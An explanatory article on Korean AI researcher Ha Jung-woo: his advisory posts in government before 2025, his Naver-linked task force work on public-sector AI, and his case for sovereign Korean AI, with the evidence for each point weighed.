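# Ha Jung-woo's advisory roles in Korean AI governance before 2025

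## Which government advisory posts did Ha Jung-woo hold before 2025?

Ha Jung-woo (하정우) is a South Korean computer scientist who led AI research at the internet company Naver and has since held two senior AI posts in the Korean government. He was born in Busan in 1977, worked as a software engineer at Samsung SDS from 2003 to 2006, and received a doctorate from Seoul National University in 2015, according to a speaker notice from its computer science department. He joined Naver the same year, led its CLOVA AI Research group from 2017 to 2020, and then headed its AI Lab. He led the development of HyperCLOVA, the large language model for Korean that Naver unveiled in May 2021. In June 2025 President Lee Jae-myung made him the first senior presidential secretary for AI, a new office in charge of national AI investment and infrastructure policy (The Korea Times, 2025). Ha left in April 2026 to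 stand in a parliamentary by-election in Busan, where he conceded to the winner, Han Dong-hoon (Kim Su-yeon, 2026, *하정우 "한동훈 후보 축하…결과 겸허히 받아들인다" 패배 승복*). On 31 August 2026 he returned to government as standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential committee that sets AI strategy and settles disputes between ministries (Choi and Ahn, 2026, *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"*).

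Before 2025 Ha was a Naver executive who also advised the government, mostly under President Yoon Suk Yeol. The sources mention four advisory posts from those years. Two were with the Digital Platform Government Committee and are well established. The third, on strategic technology, is supported only by a line in Ha's own lecture slides, and the fourth only by an undated web profile. The sources contain no evidence that Ha had a seat on the National AI Committee, which Yoon launched in September 2024 and which would have been his most prominent advisory post.

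### How advisory committees work

Korean presidents and ministries take much of their technology policy to committees made up of ministers, other senior officials and private members from business, academia or civil society. On a presidential committee, the president appoints the private members. *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today*, by Cha Min-young of Asia Economy, reports that Yoon did this in person at the launch ceremony on 2 September 2022. Asia Economy's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'* reports that the Cabinet approved a regulation on 30 July 2024 giving that committee's private members two-year terms.

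Private members tend to hold most of the seats, but this majority does not give them the power to decide. The Digital Platform Government Committee had 19 private members, out of a total that the World Economic Forum's *Digital Platform Government* gives as 30. *Korean big tech firms join Korea's AI strategy council* (Lee, 2024) describes the usual process for a council launched in April 2024 by the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for AI policy. Members discuss a problem and propose a policy. The ministries concerned review the proposal and, if they approve it, draw up a plan to carry it out. Advisers therefore have valuable access to the ministers who would act on their ideas, but those ministers can choose not to act.

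The line between advice and command blurs when the president is closely involved. Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched* reported that after the 2022 launch Ryu Je-myung, who had headed the committee's preparatory team, promised a "practical committee" that would draw up major tasks directly with the president. In 2024 Yoon went further and chaired the National AI Committee himself, though lawyers still saw that body as closer to advice than to command. President Lee's government replaced it with the National AI Strategy Committee in September 2025. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the earlier committee dealt with AI policy, research and investment strategy, infrastructure and regulation, and the new decree added coordination between ministries and checks on whether they had done what was required. Shin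 & Kim expected the new committee to move beyond simple advice, and its private vice chair now serves full time. Ha's current role differs from his roles before 2025 in roughly the same way.

Private members also keep their jobs. The title page of Ha (2024), *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략*, a set of lecture slides on hyperscale AI (the usual Korean term for very large general-purpose models), lists two Naver posts above his government posts, next to a Naver email address. Ha gave the lecture in April 2024, apparently around the 19th, because one slide dates Meta's release of its Llama 3 model to "last night". He was both a Naver executive and a presidential adviser at the time, and the slides do not separate the two roles.

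### The Digital Platform Government Committee

Ha's best-documented post was on the presidential advisory committee for digital platform government, which launched on 2 September 2022. Digital platform government was one of the Yoon administration's 110 national tasks, a plan to connect public data and services on a single platform on which companies could build alongside the state. Koh Jean (고진, also written Go Jin or Ko Jin) chaired the committee. Asia Economy's report on the launch listed Ha, then head of Naver's Clova AI Lab, as chair of the AI and data subcommittee. The other two members it listed were Hwang Hee, chief executive of Kakao Healthcare, and Bae Soon-min, who ran an AI unit at the telecoms company KT. All three worked for companies with an interest in selling AI. By comparison, a professor from the science university KAIST chaired the infrastructure subcommittee.

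The evidence for this post is strong, though it does not include the appointment letter. A newspaper printed Ha's name and role on the day of the launch. Ha was still using the title in April 2024, and it also appears in SEMICON Korea's *Jung-Woo Ha*, a speaker biography for a semiconductor trade show. The biography is undated, but it must be from January 2024 or later because it lists Ha as head of Naver's Future AI Center, which opened that month. Both later items presumably come from Ha, so they add little independent confirmation, but they show that the appointment lasted at least a year and a half. It is less clear when it ended. Koh was a former chairman of the committee by September 2024, but that does not establish whether Ha had left too.

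In 2023 the committee also set up the Public Hyperscale AI Task Force, led by Ha, to bring large AI models into government work. English sources translate its name in different ways. SEMICON Korea uses "public frontier AI TF", and Asia Economy's June 2025 profile, *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon*, uses "Hyper-scale Public AI Team". Ha's slides give the Korean original, 초거대 공공 AI TF. The task force was a working group inside an advisory committee, so any standing Ha had as its leader came from that committee. The evidence for this role is also solid, since a newspaper and two biographies agree on it, but none of them gives a start or end date.

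### The National Strategic Technology Special Committee

Ha's April 2024 title page also lists him as a member of the National Strategic Technology Special Committee (국가전략기술 특별위원회). This committee has a firmer legal basis than a task force because it works under the National Strategic Technology Promotion Act, which covers twelve fields that the state treats as vital, including semiconductors, batteries, quantum technology and AI. *Ministry of Science and ICT to Refine '12 National Strategic Technologies'* (Financial News, 2025) reports that a second committee held its first meeting in May 2025 with 25 members. Sixteen were private experts and nine, including the chairman, came from government.

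One open question about Ha's membership is which body the committee belonged to. Ha's slides place it under the Ministry of Science and ICT, which announced the 2025 meeting. But its government members came from across the state, including the finance, defence and foreign ministries and the National Intelligence Service, which is strange for one ministry's internal panel. The ministry may have been the part of government that Ha dealt with. Financial News gives the committee's legal basis without naming a parent body, so Ha's label is best taken as his own shorthand.

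The other is the dates. Since the second committee first met in May 2025, Ha must have belonged to the first one, but the sources only show him there in April 2024. Financial News named KT and LG Science Park as the companies with AI experts on the second committee and did not mention Naver. That fits with Ha having left by then, though the newspaper named only five companies and there were 16 private seats. The case for this post therefore rests on one line that Ha wrote about himself. It is still decent evidence, because membership of a statutory committee is easy to check and Ha put the claim on the front page of a public lecture.

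### The Public Data Strategy Committee

The fourth post is the least certain because only one source for it has been found. DeepAI's *Jung-Woo Ha*, a profile on a website that collects AI research papers, lists Ha as an "Advisory member" of the Public Data Strategy Committee, which it associates with the prime minister.

The profile is undated, but its contents suggest 2021 or early 2022. It lists Ha as head of Naver AI Lab and co-director of two joint centres that Naver ran with Seoul National University and KAIST. It omits his 2024 posts at Naver Cloud and the Future AI Center, as well as the Digital Platform Government Committee, which he would probably have listed if he had already joined it. If this dating is right, this was probably the earliest of the four posts, and Ha may have taken it up before Yoon came to office.

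"Advisory member" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a full member of the committee or an expert whom the committee consulted occasionally. Ha's 2024 slides do not mention the role, which would make sense if it was minor or had already ended. Ha probably advised this committee in some form, but the evidence is too weak to support further conclusions.

### Posts outside government

Short biographies of Ha often list his government posts alongside others that look official but are not. Ha was co-president of 과실연, a civil society association for science policy whose full name means roughly "national coalition for a sound scientific society", and he also headed its AI policy institute. According to the June 2025 profile in Asia Economy, as co-president he lobbied the government from outside for a dedicated AI ministry.

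Ha was also a co-chair of the AI Future Forum. A forum of that name belongs to 과실연, and Asia Economy's *"AI into Civil Society" Founding of Gasulyeon AI Future Forum* lists 16 co-chairs, among them a lawyer at Kim & Chang, professors at Seoul National University and the head of technology at Google Korea. With so many co-chairs, the title indicates little more than good connections in the field. Ha also belonged to the National Academy of Engineering of Korea, a learned society.

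Ha advised on a United Nations AI report on behalf of Naver, not the Korean government. The UN set up a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023, and its Korean member was Ko Hak-soo, chairman of the Personal Information Protection Commission. Ha was not a member, but in 2024 he told Asia Economy, in *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*, that Naver was taking part as a technical expert in the report the body was preparing. He joined the video meetings for the company, often at dawn Korean time, and advised on the report's technical direction. Kakao and a number of university professors also contributed.

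### Was Ha on the National AI Committee?

The National AI Committee grew out of a council that the science ministry launched on 4 April 2024. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and a university president, Yeom Jae-ho, co-chaired the 32-member council. Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, held the company's seat, and the heads of Kakao, SK Telecom and KT were also members. In July the government was preparing to upgrade the council into a presidential committee with Yeom as its deputy head, according to Yoo (2024), in *University president named as deputy head of South Korea AI committee*.

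Yoon launched the new committee in Seoul on 26 September 2024 and chaired it himself. According to the presidential office's briefing, *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), the other members were thirty private members, ten ministers, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, and a deputy director of the National Security Office. The briefing named only six of the private members: Yeom, the vice chair, and the heads of five subcommittees. Koh Jean, who had chaired the Digital Platform Government Committee while Ha served on it, headed the subcommittee on industry and the public sector. Asia Economy's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"* gave the same six names. Ha was not among them, and neither source named the other 24 private members.

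At least one of them, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran a corporate AI laboratory. Bae, then president of LG AI Research and now science minister, lists "Fellow, National Artificial Intelligence Committee" under 2024 in his official CV, which an Austrian ministry reproduced as BMBWF's *Kyunghoon BAE* (2026). The committee therefore included someone whose job was much like Ha's at Naver, so the fact that Naver's earlier seat had gone to its chief executive does not rule Ha out.

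However, much of the coverage of Ha does not mention a seat on the National AI Committee. Asia Economy's June 2025 profile of Ha and Bae credited only Bae with one. The lack of any mention is more significant in August 2026, when Lee nominated Ha to the committee's successor. *하정우, 국가AI전략위 상근부위원장으로…"산적한 AI 현안 단계적 해결"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) described Ha's career at some length, and the president's chief of staff defended the choice by recalling that Ha had been there when the new committee began. Neither mentioned membership of the old committee, though it would have been an obvious thing to add. Embarrassment about having served Yoon is a poor explanation for leaving it out, since Bae, who also serves President Lee, lists his seat openly.

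This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because these career summaries have many gaps. Kim's article omits two posts that Ha certainly held on the Digital Platform Government Committee, and Asia Economy's profile omits his chairmanship of the AI and data subcommittee. A reader relying on Kim's article alone would conclude that Ha never advised Yoon's government. Ha's April 2024 slides don't help either, because they predate the committee by five months.

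Ha's membership of the National AI Committee is therefore unconfirmed. The evidence is slightly against it, and a full list of the thirty private members would settle the question. Without that list, Ha's statements from the last months of 2024 should not be treated as the views of a committee member.

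## What did Ha do on the Digital Platform Government Committee?

Ha led two groups, the AI and data subcommittee and the Public Hyperscale AI Task Force. Their aims are well documented, but his own contribution is much less clear. No minutes are available, and no source credits him with a specific proposal.

### The committee and its plan

Yoon promised a digital platform government while campaigning for president, and his transition team had a task force on it by May 2022. According to Lee Ki-min's *Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*, he complained at the launch that some public services sent people to several websites, while private platforms offered services with a single touch. He wanted government data to combine freely with private services, which he thought would go well beyond upgrading the existing e-government. He compared the members to the people who helped found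 NASA, and admitted that he did not yet fully know how much the project would change. The members therefore had a broad aim and much room to decide what it meant in practice.

The committee had eighteen private members besides Koh Jean, whom Yoon had made chairman in July. Cha gives their term as two years and lists three members for each of six subcommittees: AI and data, infrastructure, services, working methods, industrial ecosystem, and information security. The members of Ha's subcommittee all came from industry, but some other subcommittees were more mixed. Information security had a professor, a company chief executive and the secretary general of a consumer federation, and two of the three members for working methods were professors of public administration.

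The subcommittees soon grew beyond these trios. The Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government's *Starting the Journey to Digital Platform Government*, a set of slides from June 2023, lists 53 more experts from industry, universities and research institutes. It also lists 64 people in the subcommittees' secretariats, drawn from ministries, local governments and public institutions. So any paper from Ha's subcommittee could have had many contributors.

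Ha's two-year term would have ended at the start of September 2024, and no source shows that he served a second. The committee was still active in 2025, when it issued guidelines, but Koh's departure suggests that other members may also have left when their first terms ended.

The committee's main product was a plan for implementing the platform. Koh had promised detailed plans by the end of March 2023, and the committee presented its strategy to Yoon on 14 April. By 2026 it planned to bring 1,500 public services together in one place and move 70% of the relevant government systems to the cloud. It also wanted to create the world's first use case of hyperscale AI in government, beginning with welfare services and civil petitions. The milestones for 2023 to 2025 included a trial chatbot, an "AI Welfare Assistant", and finally hyperscale AI across the whole government ("Gov AI" in the slides).

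For 2023 the committee listed 26 projects with a combined budget of 143.5 billion won, or about $110 million at the time. That total covers more than Ha's area. It includes a portal for young adults as well as the welfare assistant, and the slides do not list AI spending separately.

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced its own plan for large-scale AI on the same day. *S.Korea plans to make digital platform gov't based on large-scale AI* (Kim, 2023) describes a plan for companies to lead with government support, with a target of 10,000 software-as-a-service companies by 2026. The committee's plan contained the same target. The two bodies had evidently coordinated, which makes it even harder to trace any one idea to Ha's subcommittee.

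### The Public Hyperscale AI Task Force

Ha's task force held its first meeting on 5 June 2023, about seven weeks after the committee presented its plan. The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Platform Government Committee Holds 'Supermassive Public AI TF Meeting'* describes the task force as a channel between companies, ministries and public institutions. It was meant to make officials more efficient and improve public services through a hyperscale AI that only the government would use.

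The main difficulty was access to data. An AI model is far more useful to officials if it can draw on the government's internal documents, but sending those documents to an ordinary commercial service could expose them. The task force planned to look for solutions, such as connecting companies' AI infrastructure to a separate, secure area where a model could learn from and use internal data. The government could then use the companies' technology without building its own from scratch, while keeping its data where it could protect it.

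The Asia Business Daily attributes this idea to the task force as a whole. Ha may have suggested it, since he led the group and knew how such systems worked, but any other participant may have done so instead. The newspaper describes the idea as work still to be done. The committee had not ordered a design, and the report does not say that the task force had chosen one.

Two ministries came with projects of their own:

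- The Ministry of Science and ICT reported on its support for companies using hyperscale AI and on early applications in the public sector. It also brought plans for building up the industry in cooperation with private firms.
- The Ministry of the Interior and Safety, which runs digital government, announced plans to pilot AI services that would help officials with administrative work.

The National Information Society Agency, a public body that carries out many of the state's digital projects, also attended. The ministries and the agency had the programmes and staff. Ha's group could bring them together with the companies and suggest how to coordinate their work, which it planned to do at regular meetings.

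### How much the government had built by the end of 2024

As part of its wider programme, the committee signed an agreement in September 2023 with Sejong, the city that houses much of the central government, to extend the platform to the regions, as Smart City Korea's *Sejong City-Presidential Digital Platform Government Committee Agreement on the 18th* (2023) records. That December Koh was still promising to apply generative AI "starting from the public sector", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Gojin* (2023).

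In 2024, the National Information Society Agency ran a programme that gave public money to AI services. It was meant to speed up the public sector's use of AI and help bring about the digital platform government. The agency chose eight projects, including tools for firefighters and young farmers.

By then many public bodies were using AI in some form. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, a chapter of a review of Korea's digital government, reports on a 2024 survey of thirteen public institutions. Eight used AI in internal operations, and eight used it for services and policymaking. None used it for procurement or financial management. Most of the tools the chapter describes do one narrow job, such as summarising statements in labour complaints or helping patent examiners search for earlier inventions.

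The shared system took longer. The OECD chapter, which covers events into the second half of 2025, describes the interior ministry as still leading the rollout of a "Pan-Government AI Common Infrastructure". This seems to be the closest match to what Ha's task force had discussed, though the chapter does not connect the two. If so, officials did not have a finished government-wide AI service by the end of 2024. The work was not necessarily late, because the committee's own milestones ran into 2025. It is unclear whether the chatbot trial and the welfare assistant started on schedule.

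The committee published guidelines on using hyperscale AI in the public sector, with procedures and examples for agencies that wanted to adopt it. The 2025 edition is numbered 2.0, so there must have been an earlier one, possibly from Ha's time on the committee. The subject was close to his task force's remit, but no source names him as an author.

### Naver as adviser and supplier

All four company experts on the task force worked for firms that could sell AI to the government. Ha came from Naver and Bae Soon-min from KT, and the other two were vice presidents of SK Telecom and Kakao. Ha's position was the most sensitive because he led the group.

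Ha's lecture slides of April 2024 present Naver's HyperCLOVA X models as a business for consumers, companies and government. One slide sets out the steps a customer would take to plan, test and install a system from Naver Cloud, the part of Naver that sells AI to organisations. Ha was head of AI innovation there.

There are strong practical reasons to include such people. A plan to connect private AI infrastructure to a secure government area needs engineers who know what that infrastructure can do, and few people in Korea outside these companies had built models of this size. Public institutions told the OECD that competition with private employers made it hard to develop their own expertise in data and AI. Including four rivals also gave each a reason to object if another tried to steer the project towards its own product.

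Rivalry was a weaker safeguard where the companies shared an interest. All four stood to gain if the government bought hyperscale AI, but to lose if it bought it from OpenAI or Google. The government faced that choice within weeks of the first meeting. Daum News' *Korea to introduce hyper-scale AI for government administrative services* (2023) reported on Koh's design for the Digital Platform Government Hub, which was to link about 17,000 separate government systems and supply AI to them. OpenAI and Google were at first among the private participants, but both came off the list because of concerns about using foreign models in a government project. Naver, SK Telecom, LG Electronics and Kakao Brain remained as AI infrastructure providers.

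This decision suited Naver and fit Ha's support for sovereign AI. But Daum News does not say who made it or whether the task force discussed it, and governments have their own obvious reasons to be wary of running internal systems on foreign models. A place on Ha's task force also did not determine whether a company was included in Koh's design. LG Electronics was on the list of providers although it had none of the task force's four company experts, while KT had an expert but was not on the list.

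Naver went on to win public work. On 16 August 2024, about two weeks before the first committee term ended, Naver Cloud announced places in three state support programmes. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Selected Consecutively for 'Super Large AI' Project* gives the details:

| Programme | Agency in charge | Naver Cloud's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI services for the public sector | National Information Society Agency | Three of the eight projects: research support, fire safety and help for young farmers |
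| Use of hyperscale AI platforms | National Information Society Agency | Supplier to 36 organisations that chose it |
| AI for academic work | National IT Industry Promotion Agency | Models, cloud services and technical support in a consortium led by another company, VitaSoft |

The National Information Society Agency had also taken part in the task force's first meeting, so Ha had dealt with a body that later selected his employer. No source shows that he had any role in the selections or tried to influence them. The platform programme is especially weak evidence of favouritism because the 36 organisations chose Naver Cloud themselves. The company's announcement omits rival bids and the value of the awards, so it cannot show whether Naver did unusually well.

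The company experts may have gained a subtler advantage at the June 2023 meeting, where they heard about the ministries' projects and plans directly from the people in charge. A smaller AI company without a seat would not have had that conversation. It is hard to judge how much this was worth, because the science ministry had already announced its main plan publicly that April. The news report on the meeting mentions no conflict-of-interest rules, but it is very short and such rules may have existed.

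Published criticism of Naver's closeness to government came later and concerns other offices. After Ha became a presidential secretary in June 2025, Bizhankook's *Naver and Kakao "Smile" at Government AI Policy* quoted an official at a platform company who feared that state support would go mainly to large firms and that smaller platforms would lose market share. According to Bizhankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*, Ha answered a similar worry about expensive AI chips by saying that the government could guarantee fair and transparent access if it owned them. His answer did not address who advises the government on what to buy.

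A year later, several former Naver executives had held senior posts under President Lee, and one of them, Han Seong-sook, was his nominee for prime minister. *The 'Naver Group' Emerges as the Core of the National AI Strategy* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) reported the view that people who had built and run technology services were well suited to making AI policy. It also quoted Ahn Jeong-sang, an adjunct professor at Chung-Ang University, who wanted the government to consult a wider range of experts to keep policy balanced. Ahn was talking about Han's nomination, but the point applies at least as well to a task force whose company experts all came from potential suppliers.

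### Ha's comparison of the two committees

Ha discussed the Digital Platform Government Committee's limits on 8 September 2026, soon after he returned to government, at a meeting on the National AI Strategy Committee's first year. According to Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*, he recalled chairing a subcommittee there and said that the National AI Strategy Committee, unlike the earlier committee, could evaluate other bodies and review their budget planning, which he thought enabled it to get policies carried out.

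The earlier committee had started with bigger promises. Yoon told its members in 2022 that it was advisory in law but "not merely advisory in practice". Asia Economy reported at the launch that Koh said it would "plan, coordinate, and evaluate major projects" and report to the Cabinet every quarter. These claims can be reconciled with Ha's account, because a committee can evaluate a project without controlling the budget of the ministry that runs it.

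Ha's account fits what happened between 2023 and 2024, though he had an interest in making his new committee look stronger than his old one. His task force could discuss a shared AI system with the companies and the ministries, but the interior ministry controlled the administrative pilots and the state's digital agencies ran the support programmes.

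## Why did Ha want Korea to build its own AI, and what did Ha ask of the state?

Ha argued that a country relying on foreign AI would gradually absorb foreign values and lose control of a technology that its economy and security need. He called for sovereign AI, which a country can build and run itself and which reflects its language, culture and values. He wanted the Korean state to give it far more funding. His argument about national control has held up better than the one about culture. Both arguments suited Naver, which was selling sovereign AI abroad.

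### The cultural argument

Ha set out the cultural argument on one of his April 2024 slides, as a loop:

1. Developers train a large model mostly on data from the English-speaking world. The data carries that world's history, values and social norms as well as facts.
2. The model's answers lean the same way.
3. Users see those answers again and again.
4. What the users then write becomes training data for later models, along with text that the models produced, so the bias reinforces itself.

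The slide's example is the sea between Korea and Japan, which Koreans call the East Sea but a foreign model may label the Sea of Japan. In August 2024, Ha told the regulatory news service MLex that AI is "basically a projection of certain values" and that those values depend on where the data comes from (Yoo, 2024, *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*).

The early steps are plausible, but the slide includes no measurement of the last one. Research on a related problem gives the last step some support. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes how British and Canadian researchers found that models trained mainly on other models' output lost the rarer parts of the original data over successive generations. Korean material is a small share of any global dataset, so it could be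 lost in the same way. However, the survey also describes a study of image models in which keeping some real images in the training data reduced the damage. Developers also keep adding new human writing, and they can correct a bias once someone points it out.

### The economic and security arguments

Ha argued on security grounds that Korea should build its own AI at a National Assembly seminar on 31 July 2024, which he addressed as head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*, he said that competition between companies had become a contest between nations since the end of 2023. He gave the example of France, saying that it was trying to create its own AI domain and that the French company Mistral AI was gaining influence in Africa.

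This example does not fit the cultural argument well. Naver's *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (2024), an essay published three weeks later, notes that Mistral trained its model mostly on English data. If France gained influence, it did so through a strong AI company, and the model did not need to be especially French. African users of a French model would also face the kind of dependence Ha wanted Korea to avoid.

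The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025) describes Ha's proposal for a "third way", in which Korea would develop AI jointly with other countries, transfer technology to them and respect their control over their own data. He presented this as an alternative to a "neo-imperialism" in which powerful states use AI to dominate other countries' data and industries. He also argued that Korea could not entrust critical infrastructure for diplomacy or defence to foreign firms. The article does not date these remarks precisely, but it places the argument about infrastructure after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

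Naver gave more economic detail than Ha did. In its essay, Naver argued that large models improve as people use them, which helps the leading companies pull further ahead. In Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a statement on a European Commission website, Naver Cloud added that Koreans pay more for foreign models because foreign developers designed their pricing around English.

### What Ha asked for

Ha's clearest request was for money. On 17 April 2024 he wrote on social media that the government should do much more to support AI and put this ahead of regulation. He also wanted companies to invest more. In the MLex interview, published on 20 August, he said France, Germany, Japan and Canada were offering their industries support worth billions of dollars, while Korea was hesitant or unable to invest directly. He wanted the government to help channel massive investment into AI, but Yoo does not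 report how much he wanted.

His other requests were less specific:

- **Computing power.** Before he entered government, Ha repeatedly argued that Korean companies could not compete with global technology firms on their own, according to Bizhankook's 2025 profile. He favoured state-owned GPUs, the chips that developers use to train large models. The profile does not say when he first proposed this.
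- **Public adoption.** At the July seminar and in the MLex interview, Ha called for legislation to teach people how to use AI. No dated statement from before 2025 shows him asking the government to buy a particular amount of AI, though his task force was working on public-sector use.
- **Talent.** Ha told MLex that Korea had moved quickly to train AI specialists from 2019, but that "they are leaving the country". He did not propose a particular way to keep them.
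- **Exports.** In January 2024 he called Europe a major axis of Naver's global expansion, in The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Recognized for 'Korean AI' Sovereignty... Joins 'European AI Alliance'*. His April slides likewise presented sovereign AI as a way into foreign markets. These were company plans, and he did not ask for a specific kind of state help with them.

### The dispute with Stanford

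Ha's social media post of 17 April responded to Stanford's survey, published two days earlier. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report* reported that the United States had produced 109 foundation models in 2023, China 20 and Britain eight, while Korea had produced none. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks.

Lee Sangduk (2024) reports in *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director* that Ha complained the survey relied on a paper by Stanford's own researchers that omitted many major models. HyperCLOVA was missing, he said, even though it had nearly 100 citations, dozens of related papers and an interface for developers. He also asked whether a foreign university's report should cause such turmoil in Korea. The science ministry also disputed the count, pointing to models from Naver, LG and Samsung.

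Ha was right that the data had gaps. The count came from Ecosystem Graphs, a community database that, according to a footnote in the survey, might underreport models from South Korea and China. The same survey included HyperCLOVA in a chart of training costs, which used data from the research group Epoch AI. But HyperCLOVA dated from 2021, and the chart that caused the dispute counted releases from 2023. HyperCLOVA X, which Naver launched in August 2023, was a better counterexample, though the technical report on it that Ha cited in his slides appeared only in April 2024.

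*South Korea Moves to Address Misrepresentation in AI Research* (2024), a short news summary, reports that the chief editor of Stanford's survey was interested in working with the Korean authorities on future editions. By August 2024, the Stanford centre behind the database was describing HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X as representative Korean models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Year Since HyperCLOVA X Debut... Widening Gap with Big Tech*.

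Naver later accepted part of the blame. Its head of hyperscale AI, Sung Nakho, said in The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO*, from April 2025, that Naver had filed a claim with Stanford the year before but had neglected to publish technical reports. Stanford's 2025 edition listed one Korean model, from LG. In April 2026, Stanford was preparing to raise Korea's latest total from five to eight, including a Naver model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. These later totals come from a separate list of "notable" models that Epoch AI selects by hand, so they don't settle the argument about 2023.

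Some Koreans thought the protest focused on the wrong issue. Dr. Kim's Network's *The Sad Reality of Domestic AI* (2024) argued that Korean companies had largely failed to make a global impact, regardless of the count. The survey also provided good evidence for two of Ha's complaints. Private AI investment in Korea had fallen from $3.1 billion in 2022 to $1.39 billion in 2023, and more AI specialists were leaving the country than arriving.

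### Does cultural fit require a Korean model?

According to The Diplomat, Ha believed that even a very advanced foreign model could not fully absorb a country's language, laws and values. His slides give some reason to doubt this. They explain that developers first train a model on hundreds of billions or trillions of words, which Ha compares to making broth. Developers then adapt the model to a specialist field with thousands or tens of thousands of good examples, which he compares to cooking the dish. If that is enough to turn a general model into a financial one, a similar effort could train a foreign model to use the name "East Sea".

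Adapting a model with a few thousand examples can change how it answers, but it is a poor way to supply a lot of missing knowledge, such as local history or the details of Korean law. A developer can supply much of that knowledge by training an open model further on a large collection of Korean text, which costs more but still less than training a model from scratch.

Naver's own business depends on model adaptation. In its August 2024 essay, the company offered HyperCLOVA X to other countries as a base for models in their own languages, and argued that AI sovereignty should depend on whether a country's models reflect its norms, not on whether the country developed them with local technology. By that test, Korea could achieve sovereignty with an adapted American or French model. Naver Cloud has since moved partly in this direction. Mistral's *NAVER Cloud* describes a partnership that brings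 the French company's AI to Korean factories through Naver's cloud, so manufacturers do not have to send their data abroad.

Control is a better reason than culture to build a domestic model. A foreign supplier can raise its prices or withdraw its service, and its government can force it to do so. Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yoo-won, criticised KT's plan to develop sovereign AI with Microsoft on these grounds in April 2025. He called it absurd to import foreign technology and relabel it as sovereign, and objected to leaving a nation's fate to an American president's orders. Open models reduce this risk, because a country can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but it has no guarantee of getting the next one. The case for training a model from scratch therefore rests mostly on security, while the cultural argument supports collecting Korean data and testing models on it.

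### Could Korea afford to compete?

American private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in 2023, almost fifty times Korea's. Naver spent nearly 2 trillion won on all its research and development that year. Meta spent an estimated 650 billion won or more, about a third of that amount, on chips for a single model, Llama 3.1, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Critics thought that Korea should spend its money elsewhere. In The Asia Business Daily's *The Wave of AI Innovation*, published in February 2025, Seo Yong-seok of KAIST argued for using AI in industries where Korea was already strong, such as semiconductors, cars and shipbuilding. For security, he suggested that Korea rely on an American "AI umbrella", much as it relies on the American nuclear umbrella. The Diplomat reports that many start-up founders also saw large models as a money pit and were happy to build specialised products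 using cheap access to American models.

Ha replied that Korea was one of the few countries with nearly everything it needed, including memory chips, cloud services, data and skilled people. He also did not expect Korea to match every American advance. According to Bizhankook, he thought it more important to catch up quickly and turn the technology into successful services than to invent all of it in Korea. Naver added in its essay that a model built for one language needs less data and fewer GPUs. These arguments work well for everyday services but less well for security, where a country may need the strongest models available.

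Later events support Ha's view that Korea could build competitive models. Kim Hyun-ah (2026) reports in *AAII* that in August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Korea third in AI, behind the United States and China, and partly credited public investment. Korea's models were still much smaller than the largest foreign ones, with about 300 to 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) compared with several trillion. State support had helped Korea compete, but the two highest-scoring Korean models came from the start-ups Motif and Upstage, so the results gave no special reason to rely on Naver.

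### Naver's interest in the argument

Ha's argument also had a commercial purpose. The slides in which Ha warned of cultural dependence included one on winning foreign business with sovereign AI. In March 2024 Naver signed a memorandum with Aramco Digital, part of the Saudi state oil company, to work on AI based on an Arabic language model. In May it made an agreement with the Philippine internet provider Converge ICT. The Asia Business Daily's *Only Sovereign AI Survives... Local Champions Succeed Globally* called this a niche strategy for competing with much richer American firms. It also reported a suggestion that government support might become easier to get as domestic models came to seem more important.

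According to MLex's summary of its August 2024 interview, Ha told the news service that Naver was promoting sovereign AI "as a business model". The full article does not quote him using those words, but he did say Naver's ability to provide everything from cloud services to custom AI had helped it win contracts in countries such as Saudi Arabia.

Kim Myung-joo, president of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence Ethics, thought the strategy made sense for Naver but was uncomfortable that a company was leading the public discussion. Kim warned in The Asia Business Daily's August 2024 article *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage* that this could sound like a request for the government to help Naver, and that Naver might end up with a domestic monopoly. Kim wanted the state to support a consortium instead. Other critics dismissed sovereign AI as "marketing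 jargon", according to The Diplomat.

Besides fair access to state-owned GPUs, Ha's reply was that the leading companies would release their work as open source for others to use. This addressed the fear of a monopoly, but not whether Korea should spend so much on general-purpose models, which was the choice that mattered most to Naver. Ha's commercial interest meant that his judgement of how much support the industry needed was not independent, though it does not make his argument wrong, since a company that believed the argument would have good reason to build a business on it.

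The same reasoning appears in the government's project to build Korean foundation models, launched in June 2025. The project aims to end technological, cultural and economic-security dependence on global models, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). On 31 August 2026, as the new vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, Ha warned that export controls on the most advanced models could return at any time, citing the American control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that June. Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that Ha wanted Korea to keep the ability to build such models, but also to review whether the national project was still viable.

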